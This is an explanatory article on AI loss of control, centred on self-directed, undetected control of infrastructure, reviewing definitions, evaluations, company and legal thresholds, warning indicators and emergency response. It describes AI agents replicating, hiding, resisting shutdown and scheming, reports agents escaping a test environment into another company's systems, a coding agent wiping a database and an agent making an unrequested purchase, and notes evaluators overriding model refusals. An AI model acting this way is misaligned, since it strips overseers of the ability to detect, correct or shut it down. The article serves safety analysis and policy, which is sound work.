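# Self-directed, undetected AI control of infrastructure as a threshold for loss of control

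## What losing control of infrastructure would mean

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) defines loss of control as a situation in which one or more AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. Some researchers and policymakers hold that the risk enters a distinct stage once an AI system can direct itself, operate undetected, and take and keep control of the infrastructure it runs on or that people depend on. The point at which a system has all of these abilities at once is called the combined threshold. People can usually deal with a misbehaving system by switching it off, but past this threshold they might not know there was anything to switch off, or might no longer be able to.

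*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), an overview of dangers from AI, describes a system that could "spread across global infrastructure, hide its operations, and resist shutdown attempts", with a "point of no return" after which nobody could restore human oversight. Officials have made more cautious versions of this claim. In October 2025 Sir Ken McCallum, the head of the British security service MI5, spoke of potential future risks from autonomous AI systems "which may evade human oversight and control". He added that he was not forecasting "Hollywood movie scenarios", according to a briefing that the House of Lords Library prepared for a debate in January 2026.

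### Models, agents and self-direction

An AI model is stored as a file of numbers, called weights, and anyone who can copy and run the file has the model. Some companies keep the weights of their best models on servers they control and sell access. Anyone can download and run the weights of an open-weight model, so its developer cannot shut down every copy. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) estimates that open-weight models are 3 to 12 months behind the leading closed ones, depending on the capability. If that gap holds, open-weight models will be able to do whatever closed models can do now in about a year.

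A model's weights do nothing by themselves. An AI agent is a model plus software, which researchers call scaffolding, that connects it to tools and runs it in a loop. The scaffolding gives the model a goal and a list of available actions, the model writes out the action it selects, and the scaffolding carries out that action and feeds back the result. This loop can run for minutes or days. An agent that moved to another machine would generally have to bring both the weights and the scaffolding.

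Autonomy means carrying out long tasks without human help, regardless of who chose the task. An agent that is told to move a company's databases to new servers overnight, and does so unaided, has considerable autonomy. Self-direction means choosing and pursuing aims that no developer or user set or approved. Writers often conflate the two. In *How Rogue AIs may Arise*, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio defines an autonomous goal-directed entity as one that "sets and attempts to achieve its own goals", and includes goals it forms as steps towards a goal people gave it.

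The boundary is hardest to draw for those intermediate goals. Every agent with a long task has to form them, and most are what the user would want. Making a backup before moving a database, for example, is not self-direction. But if an agent told to keep a service running copies itself to a spare server so that an administrator cannot interrupt the job, that is self-direction. A person supplied the original goal, but nobody set or approved the aim of getting around the administrator.

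People can lose control of AI agents that are not self-directed, so a threshold of self-directed, undetected control of infrastructure is narrower than loss of control in general. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) distinguishes between people deliberately launching self-copying agents and an agent copying itself on its own initiative. Someone who launches such agents may be unable to recall them, even though every copy is still pursuing its original task. An agent acting on its own initiative faces extra obstacles. A rogue version of a leading model would have to take or recreate its own weights and might need specialised hardware to run them.

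Some existing projects fall between these cases. Casper and Mindermann cite Conway and Moltbook as evidence that agents can already pursue goals with a high degree of autonomy, and even earn cryptocurrency to keep themselves running. They report fears among scientists that some AI systems may soon become "goal-oriented invasive species in cyberspace". But if a person sets up an agent to fund itself, that person has approved the aim. The agent would become self-directed if it continued after that person told it to stop.

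### Infrastructure, and what it takes to hold it

"Infrastructure" has two meanings in this debate. Computing infrastructure is the data centres, cloud accounts, networks and devices that AI systems run on. Critical infrastructure is the physical and financial systems that people depend on, such as power, water, communications and payments. The two overlap because hospitals and banks also run on cloud platforms. Bengio, Clare and colleagues list cloud platforms as critical environments, alongside energy grids and financial systems.

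In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) distinguish losses of control by who bears them. An AI developer can lose control of its own code and internal servers, while losing control of critical infrastructure is a loss to society. They warn that an analysis that blurs these two levels becomes too diffuse to act on. An agent running unnoticed on a developer's machines would be a serious problem for the developer, but it would not yet have affected critical infrastructure such as the water supply. It might later reach that infrastructure by acquiring money, copying itself or attacking other networks, but each of those steps needs separate evidence.

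"Taking over" a system involves three acts. The first is getting access that the owner did not grant. The second is using the system, for instance to run copies of a model or move money. The third is keeping control after the owner has found out and wants the system back. The owner can then revoke passwords, cut network links, wipe and rebuild machines and, as a last resort, turn off the power. Persistence is the ability to keep operating despite all of these measures.

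An AI system needs less persistence while it is concealed, because nobody tries to remove an intruder they haven't noticed, so even a fragile foothold lasts. Whether it stays concealed depends as much on the people and tools monitoring the infrastructure as on the system itself. If an AI system ran undetected for weeks, that would therefore be good evidence about the monitoring but weak evidence about whether the system could have survived a determined effort to remove it.

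METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities, has made almost this distinction in practice. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed whether the agents at work inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", which METR defines as a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but lacked the means to make them highly robust against security and monitoring. The companies gave METR unusual access, though they could redact non-public information and leave the exercise silently. METR expected the robustness of such deployments to increase substantially within months, so the finding describes early 2026 and should not be applied to later models.

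### Active and passive loss of control

The 2026 definition depends heavily on the phrase "extremely costly or impossible". The glossary of the same publication instead uses the condition "no clear path to regaining control", as do Casper and Mindermann. These conditions can classify the same incident differently. If a cloud provider could remove an AI system only by closing several data centres for a week, the path to regaining control would be clear but "extremely costly", so control would be lost under the first condition but not the second. Anyone who has to classify an incident needs to choose between them beforehand.

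Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), in *The Loss of Control Playbook*, reviewed definitions from research, policy and safety-critical industries and found no consensus. They instead proposed three degrees of loss of control. A "deviation" causes some harm or inconvenience and is relatively easy to contain. "Bounded" loss of control causes great damage and is difficult but possible to contain. "Strict" loss of control is maximally severe and permanent, as in human extinction. The scheme helps separate small incidents from large ones, but it ties severity of harm to difficulty of recovery. An AI system that nobody could remove and that had so far done no damage would meet the 2026 definition but have no obvious place on the scale.

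Carlucci and colleagues, writing about AI systems used inside the companies that build them, consider control lost when people can no longer reliably constrain, audit, reverse or halt these systems' changes in time to prevent serious harm. Being able to shut a system down only after the harm is done would not count as control.

Control can be lost passively or actively. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), in its first edition, called a loss "passive" when people delegate important decisions to AI systems whose workings are too opaque, complex or fast for meaningful oversight. The House of Lords Library says that excessive trust in automated decisions and competitive pressure to automate could drive this. A grid operator whose software balances supply faster than any engineer can follow has moved towards passive loss of control, even if the software works exactly as it should. Loss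 of control is "active" when AI systems behave in ways that undermine human control. Someone may have designed them to do so, or the behaviour may come from misalignment, a tendency to act in ways that conflict with what developers, users or society intended.

The combined threshold concerns active loss of control, as does the chapter on loss of control in the 2026 edition. Passive loss also matters to the threshold, because a firm that has stopped reviewing what its agents do has no one watching them and has probably given them wide access too, even though no AI system did anything to cause this.

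### Capability, propensity and deployment

Bengio, Clare and colleagues say that active loss of control would require three conditions. AI systems would need sufficient capability (what a system can do if it tries) and a harmful propensity (how likely it is to try). People would also have to deploy the systems where they have, or can gain, the opportunity to do harm.

The deployment environment has three parts. Criticality is the importance of the systems the AI interacts with. Access is the channels and resources through which it can affect the world, such as an internet connection or a cloud account. Permissions are the actions it is authorised to take, such as running code or making payments. An agent may have access to a payment system without being authorised to pay anyone. Whether it could make a payment anyway depends on whether some mechanism enforces the rule or the agent has only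 been instructed to follow it.

Bengio, Clare and colleagues contrast a customer-service chatbot with a system that has access to cloud computing. The comparison is clearest if both run on the same model.

| Condition | Customer-service chatbot | Agent that administers cloud servers |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Can write code and plans, with no tools to carry them out | Same model, with tools that turn plans into actions |
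| Propensity | Short conversations, few occasions for a bad tendency to show | Same training, but long tasks with many obstacles and little supervision |
| Criticality | One shop's orders and complaints | Servers on which many other organisations may depend |
| Access | Text to the customer, a view of the order records | The provider's controls, storage, perhaps the machines that hold the weights |
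| Permissions | Answer questions, issue small refunds | Create and delete machines, change credentials, spend money |

Suppose the model has a slight tendency to avoid interruption. In the chatbot, this might produce an evasive answer, but the session still ends when the customer closes the window. The cloud agent could act on the same tendency by creating new machines or, if it can access the weights, copying them. That would still not be loss of control, because the extra machines appear on a bill and other administrators can close the account, which stops the copies. To reach loss of control, the agent would have to hide the copies or keep them running while people tried to delete them.

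If the agent lacked the tendency but the rest of the right-hand column stayed the same, it would create and delete machines all day, with great autonomy and wide permissions, and nothing would go wrong. If it had the tendency but less capability, it would make a clumsy attempt that somebody would notice. A clean record as a chatbot would provide very little evidence about either case, because the chatbot never had the opportunity to make such an attempt.

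The conditions partly depend on each other. A capable system might widen its own access, and Stix and colleagues expect that future systems could manipulate poorly informed users into granting more permissions. They still base their advice on deployment, because researchers understand capability and propensity poorly and an organisation can restrict permissions today. With an open-weight model, whoever downloads it decides whether to restrict its permissions.

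### From early warnings to something testable

People have worried about losing control to machines for nearly as long as there have been electronic computers. In the early 1950s Alan Turing wrote that people should at some stage "expect the machines to take control", as in Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon*. *Irony with a Point*, a study of Turing's writing on intelligent machines, places the line in a passage about intellectuals afraid of losing their jobs, so it is not a plain forecast. The mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960) was more direct in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, writing that a machine that learned to win a war game might win on points while sacrificing national survival, if the rules of the game did not match what people wanted. He also expected learning machines to develop "unforeseen strategies at rates that baffle their programmers". The statistician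 I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a machine better than people at designing machines would set off an "intelligence explosion".

None of them had a system to test, but by 2023 such systems existed, and METR, then called ARC Evals, proposed measuring "autonomous replication and adaptation". *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025) dates the proposal to July 2023. Kinniment, Sato and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, broke it into four abilities that a system must have without help: making money; turning money or other resources into computing power; installing its own weights and scaffolding on new machines and improving itself; and recognising when a strategy is failing and switching to another.

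The threshold leaves out escape from the developer so that it can still bound the risk if somebody leaks or steals the weights, in which case the system would have nothing to escape from. The same reasoning covers open-weight models.

Kinniment and colleagues built four agents from OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude and gave them 12 tasks that the team judged easier than full replication and adaptation. The tasks ranged from finding a password in a file system to a phishing exercise against a student who had consented. The agents completed only the easiest tasks. In the phishing exercise, one agent researched a different person with the same name. The models are now several generations old, so the results don't show what current agents can do. The study also provides almost no evidence about propensity, because the team wanted to measure ability rather than inclination. When an agent refused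 a step, a human overseer replaced the refusal with a statement that it would go ahead. This happened ten times in the phishing run, about 6% of the agent's actions.

The four abilities also don't include self-direction or concealment, and nobody in the tests was trying to take the machines back. *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* describes Anthropic's variant as giving more weight to exploiting software weaknesses and deceiving people. That variant also measured survival "in the absence of human intervention to stop the model", so a system could pass either test and still be easy to remove.

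"Rogue replication", a threat model that METR published in 2024, is closer to the combined threshold. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) defines the term as one or a few agents acquiring the ability to copy themselves, secure computing power and evade shutdown. The result would be a self-sustaining population that outlives its task and runs without anyone's authorisation. The organisation that deployed the agents might believe it had shut them down, and no single party would be able to shut down every copy.

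### No agreed list of capabilities

Companies and legislators have since written their own thresholds, but Bengio, Clare and colleagues state that experts do not agree on what combination of capabilities would be enough for loss of control, or at what level. They list seven candidates: acting and planning as an agent, deception, inferring what people believe and intend, situational awareness (including whether the system is being tested), evading oversight, persuasion, and autonomous replication and adaptation. They call the list non-exhaustive and do not indicate whether strength in one ability could make up for the lack of another. For example, a system that was excellent at hiding might need little skill at defending itself.

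In February 2026 they judged that AI systems showed early signs of such capabilities, but at levels too low for loss of control. Casper and Mindermann reached the same judgement in July, while noting growing evidence for every control-undermining capability they listed. Some experts think that AI systems will never acquire the necessary capabilities, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour first. Others consider human extinction a plausible outcome. Bengio, Clare and colleagues add that even with agreed thresholds, it would be hard to tell when a system had crossed them, because capabilities may interact in ways that researchers do not yet understand well.

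## Defining the threshold and what follows when it is crossed

A usable threshold specifies what to measure, how to measure it, and what someone must do once a system crosses it. If a company promises to tighten its security when a model "can replicate" but names no test, its engineers could disagree about whether the promise applies to a given model. If it names a test but no consequence, a model can cross the threshold without anyone having to act. Several of the thresholds now in use lack one of these parts.

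A threshold can be defined by a capability, a behaviour or an outcome. Suppose a model shows in a March test that it can set up copies of itself on outside servers. In June, an agent running on that model does so at a customer's site, and in September the copies overload a hospital's network. A capability threshold is crossed in March, a behaviour threshold in June and an outcome threshold in September.

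The capability line gives the most warning, and it still works if someone steals the model and gives it a harmful goal. But it also triggers for models that would never use the capability, and it fails if a model hides its ability during the test. A behaviour line provides evidence about propensity as well as capability, but somebody has to notice the behaviour, so it works worst against concealment, which is part of the combined threshold. An outcome line is the easiest to verify, but it comes too late for prevention, and a system that held thousands of servers without hurting anyone would never cross it.

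### How companies have moved the line

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve AI developers with published safety policies. These policies commonly include capability thresholds, which are levels at which some ability would pose severe risk and require new safeguards. Autonomous replication used to be a prominent example, but Anthropic and OpenAI have both demoted it.

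Anthropic's first scaling policy, from September 2023, made autonomous replication and adaptation a trigger for ASL-3, a stricter set of security and deployment safeguards. To measure this ability, Anthropic used a "yellow line". According to *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, a model reached this line with a success rate of at least 50% on five tasks that would each take a human expert two to eight hours. One success in ten attempts was enough to pass a task. If the 50% refers to tasks passed, a model could reach the line by succeeding in three attempts out of fifty, so it might have been nowhere near replicating reliably. The discussion is also about whether the tasks marked the threshold itself or a point safely below it, which the policy left unclear.

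In October 2024 Anthropic turned the trigger into a "checkpoint". If a model reached it, Anthropic would run further tests and speed up its work on stronger safeguards, but would not automatically have to apply them. The changelog of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explains that the company had picked replication to have some threshold while it learned more about the threats, and had come to believe that replication at the level it first considered did not warrant ASL-3. The same revision added a threshold for AI systems that can significantly advance AI development.

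Version 3.0, in force from 24 February 2026, left replication out of the capability thresholds. In the changelog, Anthropic calls it a comprehensive rewrite and gives no separate reason for the omission, so presumably the 2024 reasoning still held. The ability was growing when Anthropic dropped the threshold, and about ten weeks later *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* reported models copying themselves onto deliberately vulnerable machines.

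Version 3.4, in force since 8 July 2026, has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, one for automated research, and one for "misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings". The last comes closest to the combined threshold. It applies to AI systems that people rely on heavily and that have extensive access to sensitive assets, with a "moderate capacity for autonomous, goal-directed operation and subterfuge". They must also plausibly be able to carry out sabotage that irreversibly and substantially raises the odds of a later global catastrophe.

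This definition requires autonomy, concealment and access, but not self-direction. It concerns what the systems could do "if directed toward this goal, either deliberately or inadvertently", so a model would qualify even if it had never formed an aim of its own. The definition also doesn't require persistence. In the near term, Anthropic is mainly worried about AI systems inside AI companies that manipulate the training of their successors or the evidence about their safety. They could do that without keeping control of any machine against its owner's wishes.

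Measuring whether a model has crossed a threshold remains difficult. Anthropic revised its automated-research threshold in April and July 2026 and concedes that it has been difficult to put into practice. In a February entry in its version history, Anthropic (2026) wrote that it was becoming harder to rule out with confidence that a model had crossed an earlier version of this threshold, and that doing so took more subjective judgement than it would like.

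Anthropic previously committed not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. It now recommends that all developers whose systems cross the misalignment threshold make "a strong argument" that those systems will not carry out such sabotage, but it does not commit to following this recommendation unilaterally. It does commit to publishing a report every three to six months on its models' capabilities and propensities, its monitoring and the overall risk.

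Anthropic justifies the change as a response to a collective action problem, in which careless developers set the pace of development if careful ones pause. The company still commits to delaying development as needed if it has a clear lead with a model that crosses the automated-research threshold. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, researchers at GovAI, a governance institute, judged that being honest about constraints was better than retaining commitments that nobody would follow. They also worried that other companies would use the update as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

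OpenAI did something similar in 2025, when version 2 of its *Preparedness Framework* moved autonomous replication from the tracked categories of dangerous capability to the research categories. Only the tracked categories can delay a release. Long-range autonomy, undermining safeguards and sandbagging (deliberately underperforming in tests) are also research categories. Of the abilities most relevant to the combined threshold, that leaves mainly hacking in a tracked category.

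OpenAI said that the research categories could pose risks of severe harm but did not yet meet its criteria for tracking, and that it was still developing threat models and tests for them. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, a danger must be plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and immediate or irreversible to qualify. The measurability condition is hard to apply to concealment, because a model that is good at hiding its abilities will score badly on tests of them.

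In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz argued that defending only against moves one can describe in detail is doomed, particularly for autonomous replication. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* was milder, welcoming the research categories but raising the concern that models might undermine safeguards in ways that are hard to notice. Mowshowitz has the stronger argument on triggers, because a research category may produce good research but doesn't require anyone to act when a model becomes able to replicate.

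The tracked cyber category shows what OpenAI gave up by doing this. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in Astra, an upcoming model. It made the announcement without proof that Astra had them, which in effect puts the trigger some way below the danger point.

Google DeepMind moved towards addressing loss of control in September 2025, when it updated its Frontier Safety Framework to cover misaligned models that might interfere with operators' ability to direct, modify or shut them down, according to *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026), published by the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a think tank. Stix and colleagues count the company among those that have voluntarily committed to assess capabilities that could help AI systems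 "undermine human control". Under such an approach, any interference with the operators is a concern, and replication matters only as one means of interfering.

xAI has the most exact company threshold for loss of control, but it may also be the least informative. The Future of Life Institute (2025) reports that the threshold is a dishonesty rate below 50% on MASK, a benchmark that tests whether models lie. A model that lied 49% of the time would pass. Lying is somewhat relevant to concealment, but the score provides no evidence about whether a model can choose its own aims or take over a server.

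### Definitions in law

California's SB 53 (2025) requires large AI developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *California SB 53* (2025) includes a finding from the text that lists loss of control alongside AI-enabled hacking and biological attacks. A California State Assembly analysis sets out the definition of catastrophic risk, which uses different words. The definition requires a foreseeable and material risk that a model will "contribute to the death of, or serious injury to, more than 50 people", or cause more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also be doing one of several listed things. These include "evading the control of its frontier developer or user" and acting "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision", though the latter counts only if the conduct is a cyberattack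 or would be murder, assault, extortion or theft had a person done it.

This definition combines a threshold for behaviour with a threshold for outcomes. It covers foreseeable risk, so the harm need not have happened yet, but it excludes an AI system that evades control with no prospect of harm on that scale.

Developers must also report "critical safety incidents" to the state. Loss of control counts as one only if it causes "death or bodily injury". Developers must also report a model that deceives them to subvert their controls or monitoring, even if nobody is hurt, if it does so outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour and in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. According to the law firm ZwillGen, the deadline is 15 days, or 24 hours in some cases.

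In the European Union, companies can follow a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply with the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. The code defines loss of control as the risk that people can no longer "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model", but the definition includes no way to measure this. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, loss of control is one of four risks that providers of the most advanced models must always assess. If a provider finds the risk unacceptable, it must add safeguards and reassess the model until the risk is acceptable.

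Read literally, the European wording covers incidents that have already happened. Stix and colleagues mention a coding agent that wiped a production database despite instructions to change nothing, and OpenAI's agent Operator, which made a purchase when the user had only asked it to find the cheapest option. In both cases people failed to "reliably direct" a model. Stix and colleagues argue that the drafters cannot have meant such cases, because the code treats loss of control as a systemic risk, and systemic risks must have a "significant impact on the Union market". That reading is sensible, but it makes the definition depend on outcomes again, which the wording had seemed to avoid.

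The European deadlines for reporting serious incidents also depend on outcomes. According to BCLP's *The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a law firm's summary, companies have two days to report that a model has led to a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. An agent's takeover of a cloud account would probably fall under the five-day rule, but the company could report it only if someone noticed.

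In September 2025, US Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill that defines loss of control more broadly. Its definition of a loss-of-control scenario includes an AI system that "operates beyond the scope intended by human designers or operators", one that "subverts oversight or shutdown mechanisms", and one that "otherwise behaves in an unpredictable manner so as to be harmful to humanity". It is unclear whether all three require harm to humanity or only the last. If only the last does, a chatbot that ignored an instruction would meet the definition.

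Companies have begun to copy the legal language. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* defines loss of control as the inability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model", including when the model evades its developer's or user's controls or does something that would be a serious crime if a person did it. This combines the European definition with California's. Anthropic has also published a separate compliance framework for SB 53, with tiers for sabotage and loss of control. A company's voluntary policy may be weaker than its compliance documents, so the policy alone may not show everything the company must do about loss of control.

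In a legislative proposal published in June, Anthropic (2026) suggested that the law should require developers of the most capable models to test for loss of control and publish their findings, and should empower a government agency to intervene based on those findings. This would provide a consequence that the company no longer promises on its own.

### Degrees and warning levels

Stix and colleagues at Apollo Research derived their three degrees of loss of control from other researchers' scenarios. They reviewed 130 works and found 40 loss-of-control scenarios, of which 12 were concrete enough to estimate the economic damage. They placed these 12 on two axes, severity and persistence. Severity is how many people a scenario affects and how badly. Persistence is how hard it is to stop the AI system from doing more harm and to halt the process it has already started.

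A "deviation" becomes "bounded" loss of control at about $1.4 billion in damage. This is the inflation-adjusted value of the $1 billion threshold that a 2011 US government risk assessment used for treating a cyberattack on data as a national-level event. "Strict" loss of control begins at existential catastrophe. Of the 12 scenarios, eight were classified as bounded and four, all involving human extinction, as strict. Even the least damaging would cost around $30 billion, so all 12 were well above the lower boundary.

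The dollar figure makes the scale easier to apply but does not capture persistence. Stix and colleagues used the same damage estimate for both axes because the scenarios contained too little detail to estimate persistence separately. For the combined threshold, somebody would need to measure persistence directly, for example by how long a competent team takes to remove the system. Stix and colleagues also warn that loss of control can happen gradually, so it may be hard to tell when people lost it.

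Tkeshelashvili and colleagues at IST borrowed a method that intelligence agencies use to warn of attacks. They watch for seven indicators:

- scheming, the covert pursuit of misaligned goals while appearing aligned
- manipulation of vulnerable users or of operators, including coordination with other AI systems to get around human control
- deception
- self-preserving behaviour, such as avoiding shutdown or correction
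- unauthorised acquisition of resources, such as permissions or data
- goal misgeneralisation, in which a system competently pursues a goal that matched the intended one only in training
- drift, the gradual loss of alignment during use

Six levels, numbered from 0 to 5, describe how far these signs have spread.

| Level | Conditions |
|---|---|
| 0, baseline | No indicators in research, testing or production |
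| 1, low | Indicators only in research or controlled tests |
| 2, medium | Isolated incidents in production, or several studies that agree on one indicator |
| 3, high | Consistent patterns across deployments; two or more indicators in one system; more frequent or sophisticated behaviour |
| 4, severe | Widespread incidents; three or more indicators in one case; strategic concealment; measurable harm |
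| 5, emergency | Control mechanisms fundamentally compromised, corrective measures ineffective, harm at scale; cascading effects on critical infrastructure |

IST takes no position on the current level, but Tkeshelashvili and colleagues report that all seven indicators have appeared in experiments, academic research and production. By their own criteria, this implies at least Level 2. The higher levels are harder to apply because it is sometimes unclear whether a case must meet every condition or only one. The indicators also overlap. If a model lied about its goals to avoid replacement, an analyst could record scheming, deception and self-preservation, and three indicators in one case are a condition for Level 4.

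A more serious difficulty for the combined threshold is that the levels rise with the number of incidents people observe, and a well-concealed system produces none. The world could be at Level 2 while such a system was running. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues recognise part of this problem by noting that by Level 4 the systems may already be in use at scale, and that the time between detection and intervention may be too short for containment. They also mark a line past which people could no longer restore AI systems to a safe state without destructive measures. That line is close to the "extremely costly" condition in the 2026 definition of loss of control, and it would be a better basis for a threshold than a count of indicators.

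### Emergency response

*Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a RAND report by Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), found no clear thresholds for when an incident should trigger an emergency response. It also found that companies' safety frameworks differed on how to escalate a risk. The report recommends that governments and developers agree on a shared definition and detection criteria, that developers write and rehearse escalation protocols, and that governments consider making incident reporting mandatory. It warns that containment may fail if AI systems gain significant control over resources before anyone detects the risk.

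*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) gives the most detailed plan so far. It separates the two conditions in the 2026 definition. Responders need a plan for cases where regaining control would be extremely costly. If regaining control would be impossible, no response plan can help, and the only useful work is to build infrastructure beforehand that people can always physically disconnect.

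Gruetzemacher then distinguishes accidents from adversaries. In an accident, such as trading agents triggering one another faster than people can follow, the danger ends when something breaks the connection. For accidents he recommends automatic circuit-breakers, like the rules that halt stock trading in a crash. They should trip quickly and reset easily, and if a breaker fails, it should leave the system disconnected. An adversarial AI system adapts to what responders do, so responders need a series of increasingly severe measures, each kept in place until they verify that the threat is gone. A system past the combined threshold would be an adversary in this sense.

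Gruetzemacher's plan has three classes of response. In Class 0, responders add monitoring or isolate systems, up to a single data centre. In Class 1, they go as far as shutting down cloud regions and parts of the network. In Class 2, they shut down critical infrastructure, including power, which could disrupt medical care, food and water for billions of people. He would reserve Class 2 for cases where people are about to lose power over their own future, and would require very strong verification first.

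After containing a system, responders still have to eliminate it before they lift the restrictions, because it may start up again once the networks come back. Class 1 measures also depend on the system running on infrastructure that the authorities can reach, and a capable adversary might have spread to other machines. The best chance to stop a system comes early, during what Gruetzemacher calls the self-exfiltration window, when it has left its developer's control but has not yet built up redundant copies.

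He leaves detection and verification out of the plan, which is reasonable for a paper about response. But a concealed system would use up this early window before anyone knew there was something to respond to. Responders could make up some of the lost time only if their trigger was a sign that came before the takeover.

### How far below the danger point to set the trigger

A trigger set at the dangerous level is too late because the response takes time. Suppose a relevant ability doubles every four months, a company tests for it every six months, and new safeguards take another six months to install. A model just under the trigger at one test could keep improving for a year before the safeguards were ready. The ability would double three times in that year, so the trigger has to be set at one-eighth of the dangerous level. Slower testing or faster progress would require an even lower trigger.

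Anthropic's first policy had a margin of this kind, a sixfold buffer in effective compute, which is the computing power used in training adjusted for improvements in algorithms. If a company tests after every fourfold increase, a model just below the trigger at one test could grow fourfold by the next and still need 1.5 times as much effective compute to reach the danger point.

Anthropic dropped the fixed buffer in October 2024. It acknowledged that it had not explicitly designed its tests in one domain to establish the buffer, and that its techniques could not predict one with confidence. Under the revised policy, it would informally estimate how further scaling would affect test results. Anthropic considered the risk minimal as long as capabilities improved smoothly, but said that quantitative predictions might become necessary.

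The right safety margin depends on how much harm a false alarm does compared with a missed danger. Let C be the loss caused by acting, L the loss from failing to act when the danger is real, and p the probability that it is real. If acting prevents L, it is worthwhile when p × L > C, or equivalently when p > C/L. For example, if the loss from inaction would be 1,000 times the loss from acting, acting is worthwhile once the probability exceeds 0.1%.

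Suppose that isolating a group of data centres costs $10 million, and that leaving them connected costs $10 billion if a self-directed AI system controls them. If the probability of such control is 0.5%, the expected loss from waiting is $50 million, five times the cost of acting. If it is 0.05%, the expected loss is $5 million, and waiting is cheaper.

An organisation that follows this rule must accept false alarms. If it acted on many warnings that each had a 0.1% chance of being real, about 999 in every 1,000 interventions would be unnecessary. Staff might well start to ignore the alarm long before a real one, and the formula leaves out that risk. The formula also assumes that intervening works. If isolation succeeds only one time in five, the break-even probability rises to 0.5%. The break-even probability is lower for a safeguard that keeps working after a one-off payment. If the $10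 million bought five years of protection, a probability of about 0.0017% a month would justify it.

The rule is fragile because p is usually a guess. There is no record of past crossings from which to calculate a frequency, and informed people can differ by a factor of 100. Suppose ten experts put the probability at 0.01% and an eleventh puts it at 2%. The average is about 0.19%, so the rule favours acting, almost entirely because of one person. If the eleventh had said 0.5%, the average would have been about 0.05% and the rule would have favoured waiting, yet none of the experts could show which figure was right.

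Testing would not easily rule out rare failures. To show with 95% confidence that a failure happens less than once in 1,000 runs, a team would need about 3,000 independent runs with no failures, under conditions that match real use. Even then, a model that could detect testing might behave well in every run and still fail in real use.

The size of the loss is also uncertain. If the loss could be anywhere from 100 to 10,000 times the cost, the break-even probability could be anywhere from 1% down to 0.01%. If someone treats human extinction as an almost unlimited loss, the rule no longer helps anyone choose, because it justifies any measure at any probability above zero, including a power shutdown that could itself kill a great many people.

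Comparing expected costs is more dependable when the estimated probability is far from the break-even point. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues argue that even a 5% probability of the worst case should make loss of control a security priority. If inaction would cost 1,000 times as much as acting, that conclusion would hold even if the true probability were almost 50 times lower. Cheaper measures leave more room for error in the estimate. The figures below are invented for illustration and assume a loss of $1 trillion.

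| Measure | Assumed cost | Acting pays above |
|---|---|---|
| Extra monitoring | $1 million | 0.0001% |
| Shutting down one data centre | $100 million | 0.01% |
| Cutting off cloud regions and networks | $50 billion | 5% |
| Shutting down the power supply | $2 trillion | Never, at this loss |

With these numbers, the decision about extra monitoring would be the same whether the probability was 0.01% or 1%. Cutting off cloud regions would be wrong at 1% and right at 10%, so that decision needs a well-supported estimate. This supports responding to weak early signs, such as a capability that testers cannot rule out, with measures that are cheap and easy to undo. Shutting down networks would then require direct evidence that a system was out of control. Officials would have to agree beforehand on what counted as such evidence, since they might have only hours to decide.

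## Whether crossing it begins a distinct stage of risk

A trigger for drastic measures is worth agreeing on only if something changes once an AI system crosses the threshold. If control only got harder gradually, responses could increase gradually too. *The AI Risk Spectrum* argues that there is a distinct change in at least one case, autonomous replication. It holds that other dangerous capabilities amplify existing risks, whereas replication "fundamentally changes the game", because shutting down servers no longer works and the loss of control could be permanent.

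### The argument

Different writers have supplied different parts of the argument. Put together, it has four steps:

1. People can correct an AI system only if they notice that something is wrong.
2. They can shut it down only if there is a place to apply the shutdown, such as a machine, an account or a company that controls both.
3. An AI system that escapes both of these limits can gain resources faster than people take them away.
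4. From then on, errors stop being reversible.

The first two steps are almost self-evident. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke out of their test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. According to the Center for AI Safety's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic*, the models were loose on the internet for several days before OpenAI realised. OpenAI could have stopped them during those days, but it didn't know it needed to.

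The Foundation for American Innovation's *On the Loose* (2026) points out that the weights never left OpenAI's computers, so as a last resort somebody could have "pulled the plug". But once an agent replicates on other people's machines, there is "no single off switch", according to *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*. One blog post about the incident, *…but have the weights left the server?*, demanded that OpenAI show that no copy was running elsewhere, although its author thought such a copy unlikely. A developer would find that hard to prove because it cannot search everyone else's machines.

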